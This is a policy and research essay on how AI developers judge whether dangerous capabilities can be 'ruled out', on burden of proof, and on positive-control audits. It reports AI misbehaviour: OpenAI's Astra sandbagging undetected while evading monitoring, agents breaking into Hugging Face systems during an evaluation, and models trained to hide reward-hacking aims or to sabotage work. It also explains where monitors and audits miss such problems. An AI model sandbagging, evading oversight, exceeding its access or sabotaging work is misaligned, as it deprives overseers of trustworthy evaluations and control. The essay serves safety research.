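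According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, classifiers then began to check Opus 4's inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related information. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems. Anthropic said it would keep testing the model and might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began work on the safeguards before Opus 4 because it expected that one of its next models might need them.

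It is unclear whether the policy forced this decision. Anthropic called the decision proactive and said its policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure a model needed. But the policy also required the higher standard if Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, was less guarded about the danger. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* quotes his remarks to TIME about someone trying to synthesise a virus like the one that causes COVID: "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

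### OpenAI's precautionary ratings and Astra

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has thresholds called High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company set out plans in June 2025 for stronger safeguards and wider testing, as its models approached that level. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on its own virtual computer, as High in biology and chemistry. This was a precaution, taken without definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it also treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity as a precaution.

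On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. A model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI reached its conclusion after a few days of internal tests and consultation with experts. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's chain of thought whenever Astra acted as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

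That finding accounted for only part of the slowdown. In July, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cited both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra in explaining a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. The company later described the pause as a response to the break-in. As a direct result of the Astra finding, OpenAI required its new monitoring whenever Astra used tools. For other models of similar capability, it required the monitoring only in reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

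On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious ones made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

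OpenAI's published examples cover only a few systems, while the first condition for Critical refers to many, so even this positive rating may have involved some extrapolation. Rating the model too high would lead to unnecessary safeguards, which is usually less dangerous than rating it too low. OpenAI released the model on 3 September and at first limited its advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers.

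The precaution was therefore right in Astra's case. If OpenAI had waited for the positive finding, it would have had no reason under its framework to apply the stricter controls until 25 days later, though the Hugging Face incident would probably have led to some of them anyway.

### The split verdict on Claude Opus 5.5

By September 2026 Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons, and CB-2 concerns developing new ones. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 abilities because it is broadly as capable as earlier models that the company had conservatively treated that way, but concludes that it does not cross CB-2. Experts who red-teamed the model found that it struggled to generate new ideas, sometimes misrepresented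 the literature because it relied on abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area missed.

Anthropic applies the CB-1 safeguards without claiming to know that the model is above that threshold, but for CB-2 it claims that the model lacks an ability, based mainly on weaknesses that experts observed. It still gave Opus 5.5 broader biology safeguards, which restrict access to research help that people could use for good or harm. Sonnet 5.5, a less capable model that Anthropic also judged to be below CB-2, received only the narrower safeguards.

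Anthropic had found a similar judgement difficult in June. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of a company system card, says that the related model Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. Anthropic had revised the definition of CB-2 in late May. Its 2025 policy set the comparable threshold at substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme with expert teams.

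ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that under the revised definition, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon to cross the threshold. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic regards the change as a clarification, but a model that gives experts substantial help without being able to replace them might cross the original threshold and not the revised one. We can't compare "not crossed" verdicts from different dates without knowing which definition Anthropic used for each.

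Anthropic also relies on the Opus 5.5 verdict when it judges smaller models. It reasons that the same conclusion applies to Sonnet 5.5, which is less capable on most tests. For Haiku 5.5, its smallest model, it ran only automated biology tests and compared the results with those of stronger models already judged to be below CB-2. This saves effort and is reasonable if the first verdict is correct, but if that verdict is wrong, Anthropic could clear several models by the same mistake.

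### A report from outside the companies

When Anthropic or OpenAI reports that it cannot rule out a danger, it can change how it handles the model, which outside evaluators usually can't do. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, assessed 18 models from seven developers. It uses "red lines" for intolerable levels of risk and "yellow lines" for early warnings. A model below the yellow line can be deployed routinely with continued monitoring, one between the lines needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and crossing the red line requires a halt.

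The laboratory found that none of the models had crossed a red line or the yellow line for cyberattacks. It was "unable to rule out" that most of the models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and said any stronger claim would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. This is a milder warning than Anthropic's about Opus 4, because the laboratory was unsure whether its models had crossed an early-warning line, while Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4 had crossed the danger threshold itself.

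The report's own rules would call for controlled deployment of a model in the yellow zone. But the developers of 13 of the 18 models had already released the weights, so nobody could impose new controls on copies already downloaded. A developer that wants to act on a "cannot rule out" finding about an open model needs to make that finding before releasing the weights.

### What an informative report contains

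In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, objected mainly that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published evaluation scores without explaining why those scores indicated safety. For example, OpenAI's model o3 nearly reached the ceiling of one biology test and matched or beat human experts on three others. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of the High threshold but did not explain how it had determined that o3 was below it.

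A reader needs to know the threshold score on the test as well as the threshold in the policy. OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges, yet its research agent, Deep Research, solved 70% of them. The company didn't say what score would have been sufficient.

The report should also give the number of tasks and attempts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed all four of Anthropic's network hacking challenges. Even if we treat these as independent draws from all such challenges, four failures cannot rule out a success rate of up to about 53% at the usual 95% confidence level. How evaluators count attempts can matter just as much. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on an AI research test, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in at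 least one of ten attempts, because developers can probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. Such a model has a 65% chance of passing under that rule, but only a 10% chance with one attempt.

To judge the elicitation, readers need to know which tools, prompts, fine-tuning and computing budget the testers used, and whether they tested a version without safety training. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured scores of 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for its predecessor. METR had already obtained 0.51 from the predecessor. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable, but the gap between the two testers' scores for the predecessor was ten times the gap Anthropic measured between the two models. Stein-Perlman also discusses the low scores from Meta's hacking tests, which the Naptime project later raised with better scaffolding. He thinks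 Meta was right that the model was not dangerous but wrong to think that its tests had shown this.

Human baselines help readers interpret a score. DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests on CBRN weapons without comparing them with human performance, so readers could not tell whether the model was weaker than an expert. A baseline can mislead if the people and the model work under different limits. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by outside researchers, examines a test in which people and models design RNA sequences. The people had up to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens, the units in which it reads and writes text. The reviewers estimate that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources.

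The report should name any known gaps in the testing, including whether the model could have sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra could sandbag evaluations undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This does not weaken the Critical rating, which relies on what Astra did. But if a similar model scored low, testers would need separate evidence that it was trying.

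Finally, a company should say which result would change its verdict, preferably before it runs the test. Anthropic said in its report on Sonnet 3.7 that one biology benchmark, LAB-Bench, was no longer valid for ruling out danger. It later reported that the Claude 4 models scored below the benchmark's threshold, but did not mention the earlier warning. A rule published in advance would have made that change obvious.

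An informative report on a hypothetical model might include these details. The company will apply safeguards unless it can show that the model succeeds at a given attack in less than 1% of attempts. Testers gave a version without safety training a debugger and eight hours per attempt, and it succeeded once in 473 independent trials. Human experts with the same tools and time succeeded in 40% of attempts. The testers did not try fine-tuning, and the tasks covered only one kind of server. A second success would have led the company to apply the safeguards. A reader who thinks fine-tuning would help a great deal can reject the conclusion and explain exactly why.

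### Replies to the critique and the reports of 2026

Several readers answered Stein-Perlman in the discussion below his essay, but none of the three companies did so in its own name. One reader thought his argument was circular because he had not said who decides what counts as a good evaluation. Another defended Anthropic's high test thresholds, arguing that existing tests leave out long-term memory and continual learning, which real work requires. This would be a good reason to set a high threshold, but a company that relies on it should explain it. The same reader agreed that Anthropic's lack of transparency about its reasoning was a problem.

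Stein-Perlman doubted that evaluation results would have much effect on companies' safeguards or release decisions. OpenAI changed its internal work within a day of reaching its conclusion about Astra, which is evidence against that prediction.

Some reports from 2026 give more detail. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test built from real engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, and the company says a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85%. Because Anthropic stated that figure, outsiders can dispute it. METR's external tests gave results consistent with Anthropic's conclusion that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research.

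On other questions, the evidence has become harder to check. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* describes how Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, became too capable for the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out dangerous autonomy. On one task, the threshold was a 100-fold speed-up, and the model reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold. According to the essay, the verdict then depended mainly on an internal survey of 16 people. Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out this threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

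Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6, but argues in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* that the company's process "is breaking down". Later that month, Anthropic rewrote its policy. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of its evaluations, the company now focuses less on whether it can rule a capability in or out and more on assessing overall risk.

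The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 reached a similarly mixed judgement. They agree that the model probably does not cross CB-2, but the verdict may depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. Anthropic had also disclosed no independent assessment of these dangers, although it had given outside evaluators access for other risks. Anthropic has become franker about uncertainty in its reports, and at least one report gives a clear test threshold. But readers still have to trust the company's judgement on CB-2, where a mistake could be most harmful.

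### Objections to the phrase

A company could say that it "cannot rule out" a danger in almost any model, and no later discovery would prove it wrong. If it says so about every model, the phrase becomes a routine hedge. Under a rule-out standard, however, a company that uses the phrase takes on burdens. OpenAI pays for extra monitoring and warns that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, and Anthropic accepts that its classifiers will sometimes interfere with harmless requests. The companies also haven't used the phrase about every model. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 in Sonnet 4 on the same day that it said it couldn't for Opus 4, and OpenAI rated Astra's predecessor as High, not Critical. If a company uses the phrase but adds no safeguard, readers have good reason to treat it as a hedge.

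The phrase also doesn't indicate how likely the danger is. OpenAI used it about Astra and confirmed the danger less than four weeks later. Anthropic used it about Opus 4 in May 2025, and in September 2026 still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passed the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons.

One reply is that the decision does not require an exact probability. In the previous section's example, the safeguards were worth keeping whenever the probability of danger was above 10%. "We cannot rule it out" could then mean "we have not shown that the probability is below 10%", which is precise enough to act on. This works only if the company states its cut-off. Publishing a range for the probability would help even more, because governments and customers may weigh the losses differently.

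If every new model gets the same warning, people may stop paying attention to it. Anthropic now treats even Haiku 5.5 as meeting CB-1, for example. Ignoring the warning matters less if the safeguards for that threshold have become standard, since they protect people whether or not anyone reads it. Information about the next threshold, such as CB-2, is then more useful. But simple tests are less useful there, so companies have to rely more on expert judgement.

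gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* proposes warning levels below CB-2. It points out that Anthropic added protections against new weapons even though it had judged that Mythos 5 did not cross that threshold, and argues that the present system is biased towards verdicts of "not crossed". Intermediate levels would let a company strengthen its safeguards gradually, much as the Shanghai laboratory's yellow lines are meant to do. They would also make the company's decisions easier to check. Anthropic's broader safeguards for Opus 5.5 may well be the right choice, but the company gave them to a model that it had judged to be below the threshold, so an outsider can't use the threshold to predict when the company will add or remove them.

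## Who should have to prove what, and to what standard?

People often say that a rule-out standard puts the burden of proof on the developer. "Burden of proof" can mean three things, which lawyers distinguish. The burden of production determines who must supply evidence. The burden of persuasion determines the default conclusion if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to overturn that default. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must supply evidence of guilt, the default is acquittal, and a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

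A rule for AI can combine the burden of production, the default and the standard of proof in different ways. A law might make a developer publish every test result but let it release the model unless a regulator proves danger. The developer would then have the burden of production, but release would still be the default. Another law might require strong safeguards by default but let the developer remove them after a single test finds no danger. That default is cautious, but the standard of proof is so low that a poor test would be enough to remove the safeguards.

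### How the stakes set the standard

How strong the evidence should be depends on the two losses in the earlier model, where using safeguards loses C and leaving a dangerous model unprotected loses L. In the example of 100 models, 20 of them dangerous, the test clears 76 of the 80 harmless ones, and dropping their safeguards saves 76C. Each dangerous model that the test misses adds a loss of L − C. If L is 10 times C, each miss adds 9C, so the savings outweigh the added losses if the test misses no more than eight of the 20 dangerous models. If L is 100 times C, each miss adds 99C, so even one miss outweighs the savings.

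Under the earlier break-even formula, the highest tolerable miss rate for these models, 1 − s, is 3.8 / (L/C − 1). When the stakes rise tenfold, the tolerable miss rate falls to roughly a tenth, because the benefit from harmless models stays the same while each miss does more harm.

A developer also has to show that its test is this sensitive. It can do this by trying the test on independent cases with a known danger. The last column of the table gives the number of cases needed to show the required sensitivity with 95% confidence, if the test detects the danger in every case.

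| Loss as a multiple of the cost of safeguards | Highest tolerable probability of danger | Required sensitivity | Known cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.58 | 6 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.96 | 77 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.996 | 787 |

The required sensitivity also depends on the prior, p. If L is 100 times C, a developer that thinks p is 0.02 needs a sensitivity of only 0.53, while a critic who thinks p is 0.5 will ask for 0.99. They could agree about everything the test found and still disagree about whether the test was sensitive enough. A developer that can choose its own prior can lower its own standard of proof, so it should have to defend its prior too.

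The developer pays for safeguards and delays, but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. If L is 100 times C for society and the developer would bear only a tenth of L, its own ratio of L to C is 10. It could then rationally accept a test with a sensitivity of 0.58 when the public needs 0.96. This is a reason to let someone else set the standard. The developer should still bear the burden of producing evidence, because it has the model, the training records and the staff who know how to elicit the model's abilities, and can usually supply evidence more easily than anyone else.

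### A comparison with drug trials

Medicine has a similar problem when a company wants to show that a new drug is about as effective as an existing one. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers start by assuming that the new drug is worse by at least a set margin, and the company has to provide data that rule this out.

Suppose an existing drug cures 80% of patients, and a new drug passes only if its trial rules out a cure rate more than 10 percentage points lower. Researchers give each drug to 50 patients, and 40 recover in each group. They find no difference, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16 points worse to 16 points better, so the new drug fails. With 300 patients in each group and the same cure rates, the interval is about 6 points either way, and the new drug passes. Like the small trial, a safety evaluation with too few attempts can find no problem without ruling one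 out.

Non-inferiority trials also have a problem much like weak elicitation. If many patients in both groups stop taking their pills, the two groups' results converge, so careless work can help the company by making a poor drug seem as good as the existing one. Regulators therefore ask for evidence that the trial could have detected a difference, such as earlier trials in which the existing drug clearly beat a placebo.

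The analogy is weaker for choosing the margin. Drug regulators can base the margin on the measured effect of the existing drug, but AI developers have no record of catastrophes to show how much extra risk is tolerable. Trial patients also broadly resemble later patients, and a drug doesn't act differently because it is in a trial. A regulator can withdraw a drug after the first reports of harm, but a developer can't recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

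Drug regulation also separates the company that produces the evidence from the body that judges it. Food and drug manufacturers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their products' safety, and Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that AI companies should no longer be an exception. Their example is Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which Google reported had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. Google then accelerated its work on safeguards in case later versions reached the critical level. Newman and colleagues welcome the disclosure, but object that Google alone decided where the threshold was, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next.

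### Declare and Justify

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers publish and justify each assumption behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review the justifications. Developers could withhold details that might alert attackers to a new kind of threat.

Three of the assumptions concern the model that the developer has tested:

- the evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm;
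- a model that fails the test tasks could not succeed at the real, more complex task;
- the evaluators have elicited the model's abilities adequately.

Seven more assumptions concern future models. Two of these are that warning signs will appear in time for a test to detect them, and that the developer tracks everything that makes models more capable, including better data and algorithms as well as computing power.

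Suppose a developer argues that its model can't break into company networks, citing the model's failure to break into 20 test servers. The developer would have to explain why an attacker couldn't use the model another way, such as to write messages that trick employees into giving up passwords. It would also have to show that a model able to break into a real network would succeed on the test servers, and compare its elicitation with what a skilled attacker could do. A reviewer who rejects one of these explanations can then say which part of the safety argument fails.

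As in their other paper, Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about tests for misuse by people than about tests for harm a model might cause autonomously. For autonomous harm, they see no clear way to show that elicitation was adequate or that the test tasks are valid. They also find that nobody can yet rigorously justify several assumptions about future models. For instance, evaluators have no established record of accurate forecasts, and models may become dangerous before there have been enough generations of them to build such a record.

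Under the proposal's strict default, regulators could halt development if evaluations reveal a high enough probability of danger, or if the developer doesn't justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, reviewers would have to judge that the assumptions hold with very high probability. If an argument depended on all ten assumptions, and each independently had a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all ten held would be only about 60%. Applied strictly today, the proposal would probably stop much of the work on the most capable models, since its authors believe that some of the assumptions can't currently be justified. Someone who thinks such a halt would sacrifice too much could still support requiring developers to declare their assumptions, with a weaker default. This would at least show which parts of a safety argument have little support, though it wouldn't reveal assumptions that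 neither the developer nor the reviewers had noticed.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks below acceptable levels. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) replaced that commitment with a narrower one. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry still call for a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained, but Anthropic does not commit to following them if its competitors do not.

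Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which the policy defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then delay until it can make the strong argument or no longer believes that it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the argument, and it will delay until its own protection is at least as good.

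This partly reverses the burden of persuasion. The old policy treated doubt about a model as a reason to apply safeguards, whereas the new one releases Anthropic from its commitment to delay when there is doubt about competitors. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

The company has nevertheless taken on a greater burden of production. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it decides to proceed largely because competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must then approve the report. It also promises to keep or improve its existing ASL-3 protections.

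Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish. The company has kept applying safeguards despite this uncertainty, but found that the uncertainty weakened its case for other companies and governments to act. It also thought that some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, citing a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

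Critics and defenders disagree about what the old policy had promised. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe it as a commitment to pause. Holden Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says he led the rewrite and thinks it was right, but concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause unilaterally. In a discussion of his essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had said to hold the company to the policy as an explicit commitment. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word, and that some have concluded that safety commitments from AI laboratories are worthless.

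Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and by July it had added that it would "strongly consider" doing so. It used that freedom in November, within two weeks of its stock market debut. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks, to January. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, described the postponement as proactive and not a response to a safety problem.

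The postponement is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make a serious sacrifice without a binding rule. But outsiders can't rely on a company to do something merely because it is free to do it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. The old policy was closer to a requirement, although Anthropic had written it and could rewrite it. Amodei now wants mandatory testing by government agencies or independent organisations.

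### The European code and OpenAI's proposal

The European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories that develop the most capable models must define levels of risk and proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. They must include a safety margin that accounts for later gains in capability, weak elicitation and safeguards that people get around. When they evaluate a model, they must use state-of-the-art elicitation, try to minimise sandbagging, and at least match the elicitation that a realistic attacker could achieve.

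The code therefore makes developers allow for the two main reasons a test score can understate a model's real ability, which are better elicitation and further progress. It doesn't say how large the margin should be, so each developer has to choose a figure and justify it. This may be unavoidable, since Anthropic gave up its own fixed margin in 2024 because it had no reliable way to set one. But two companies could sign the same code and apply very different standards of proof.

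OpenAI has proposed limits that would apply before anyone had found a specific danger. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They also want to limit how far AI can surpass people, with limits that could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They think the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, or how well a monitor can predict a model's misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

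The main measure of capability would be perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts the next piece of a text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the logarithm of perplexity for several OpenAI models. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they can monitor models better, for instance with a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

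Such a limit would avoid one common source of false assurance. A developer would have to stop at the threshold even if every test for dangerous capabilities had come back negative, so a danger couldn't slip through just because nobody had thought to test for it.

But perplexity can miss increases in capability. Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its perplexity, and that results are hard to compare between companies that use different data. The Greek technology site Infocom reports that outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures, and it shouldn't be relied on for much more than that.

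OpenAI's post doesn't define "sufficient" safeguards or say who would judge them, and Infocom notes that it leaves enforcement and the role of governments open. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman acknowledged that this was a high-level idea and "the details will matter a lot". One of those details is how a developer would demonstrate monitorability. If it reported only that its monitor had found no misbehaviour, a reviewer would still need to know whether the monitor could have detected it.

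### Objections to a heavy burden

A developer can't prove that a dangerous ability is absent, since someone might always find a better way to elicit it. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei on a related point: "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero". No model could pass a rule that required certainty. But under the loss model, a developer need only show that the probability of danger is below C/L, which is sometimes possible for misuse. This is harder to show for autonomous harm, where the necessary assumptions may have no good justification. In that case, a reasonable rule would let the developer show that its safeguards would work even if the model had the ability.

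Too high a standard of proof also causes avoidable losses. In the example with L at 10 times C, relying on a test with a sensitivity of 0.9 reduces the expected loss from 10 to 4.2. A regulator who insisted on 0.99 would reject that test and keep the safeguards on every model, making the expected loss 5.8 higher than necessary. The argument for an asymmetric burden therefore supports matching the standard to the stakes, including setting a low standard where little could go wrong.

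Delay can also deprive people of benefits. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writes for OpenAI that advanced AI could speed up the development of medicines and strengthen critical infrastructure, although he also supports mandatory safety rules. Someone who dies before a treatment arrives gains nothing from its later approval, so these losses belong in C. Including them lowers the required sensitivity. If L had been 100 times C and the lost benefits doubled C, the requirement would fall from 0.96 to 0.92. If they made C ten times as large, it would fall to 0.58. People who expect enormous benefits from AI therefore have a reason to accept weaker evidence, if delay would forfeit those benefits and they count the possible harm just as fully.

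Anthropic's main argument for changing its policy was that a careful developer that stops alone may simply hand the lead to less careful ones. If the others would soon build an equally dangerous model, stopping prevents much less than L, and it could increase the danger if the careful developer's safety research stops too. I think this is the most serious objection to a burden that a company imposes only on itself. But it applies mainly to pauses, since Anthropic found that it could introduce the ASL-3 safeguards alone at reasonable cost. Every leading company can also make this argument at once, citing the others as its reason to continue. And according to Mowshowitz, Amodei concedes that a company can set a good example from second place.

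The obvious remedy is a rule that applies to all the leading developers. Anthropic says third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position, and that it made such decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. Until such a rule exists, a company that cites its competitors should have to provide evidence about them, as Anthropic's policy requires in its Risk Reports.

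Finally, a company may avoid testing for a dangerous ability if finding it would bring expensive obligations. This is a serious problem when the safeguards are off by default, because a company that doesn't test can carry on as before. Under a rule-out standard, a company that doesn't test has to keep the safeguards on, so it has a reason to test. It may lose that reason if no test could ever meet the standard.

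The rule's trigger can also recreate the incentive. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only if the company itself concludes that a model is highly capable, so a company under such a rule could avoid review by never reaching that conclusion. In April 2026 Anthropic reduced this problem by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review. A rule could go further by starting the obligations on a fixed date, or at an amount of training that the developer has to measure anyway.

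## How can evaluators show that their tools would have found the problem?

The most direct way to check a detection method is a positive control. Evaluators plant known problems in models, hide them from the investigators and count how many the investigators find. The share found is an estimate of the method's sensitivity.

A test with planted problems should give investigators the same tools, time and access as the pre-release audit it supports. Some of the models should have nothing planted in them, because otherwise an investigator who flags every model would get a perfect score. Investigators should commit to their verdicts before anyone reveals the answers.

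### Blind auditing games

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known exercise of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They first trained a model on invented documents that described errors in its reward model, the automated grader that scores its answers during training. They then trained it to exploit those errors and conceal that aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim or how it had been trained. Three teams discovered the aim, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal features. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not discover it.

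The game shows that investigators with enough access could find this particular aim. Three of the four teams succeeded, but because they all examined the same model, this doesn't mean they would find 75 of a hundred different aims. The same people can't play again because they know the answer.

AI agents can repeat a search for planted problems without remembering earlier attempts. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. Even if those ten were a random sample of all the problems a model might have, this result would be consistent with a sensitivity as low as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level.

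In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested many more models. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 versions of an open model. The behaviours included flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were also trained, either weakly or strongly, not to confess. An AI investigator examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

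With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, in which a second model writes many varied openings for the target to continue, it succeeded in 58.0%. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on versions that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On versions that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training, success averaged 22.2% across the tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. With the earlier prior of 20% and specificity of 0.95, an audit that found nothing would reduce the probability of a hidden problem to about 3% at the 86.6% success rate, but only to 17% at the 22.2% rate.

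Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of these versions a future frontier model would most resemble. Their scoring is also generous, because a real auditor with ten suspicions would still have to work out which one was right. Each tool had almost 900 runs, but these covered only 14 behaviours, so the results are a less certain guide to how the tools would perform on other behaviours.

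### Testing a company's own audit

Anthropic has run a positive control on the audit it uses for its own releases. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to reach a verdict, and he classified all five models correctly.

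The automated agent did much worse without him, since its summary reports and average scores pointed to only one saboteur. It had usually flagged sabotage by the other two models in individual transcripts, but those flags were lost among thousands of transcripts showing milder misbehaviour. The control therefore revealed a weakness in how the audit reported its findings, which evaluators could easily have missed if they had checked only whether the agent could provoke sabotage.

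A test that finds three saboteurs out of three could still have a sensitivity as low as 37%. These models also did not try to hide what they were doing. Treutlein and colleagues recommend repeating the test with models that conceal their aims or behave well when they recognise an audit.

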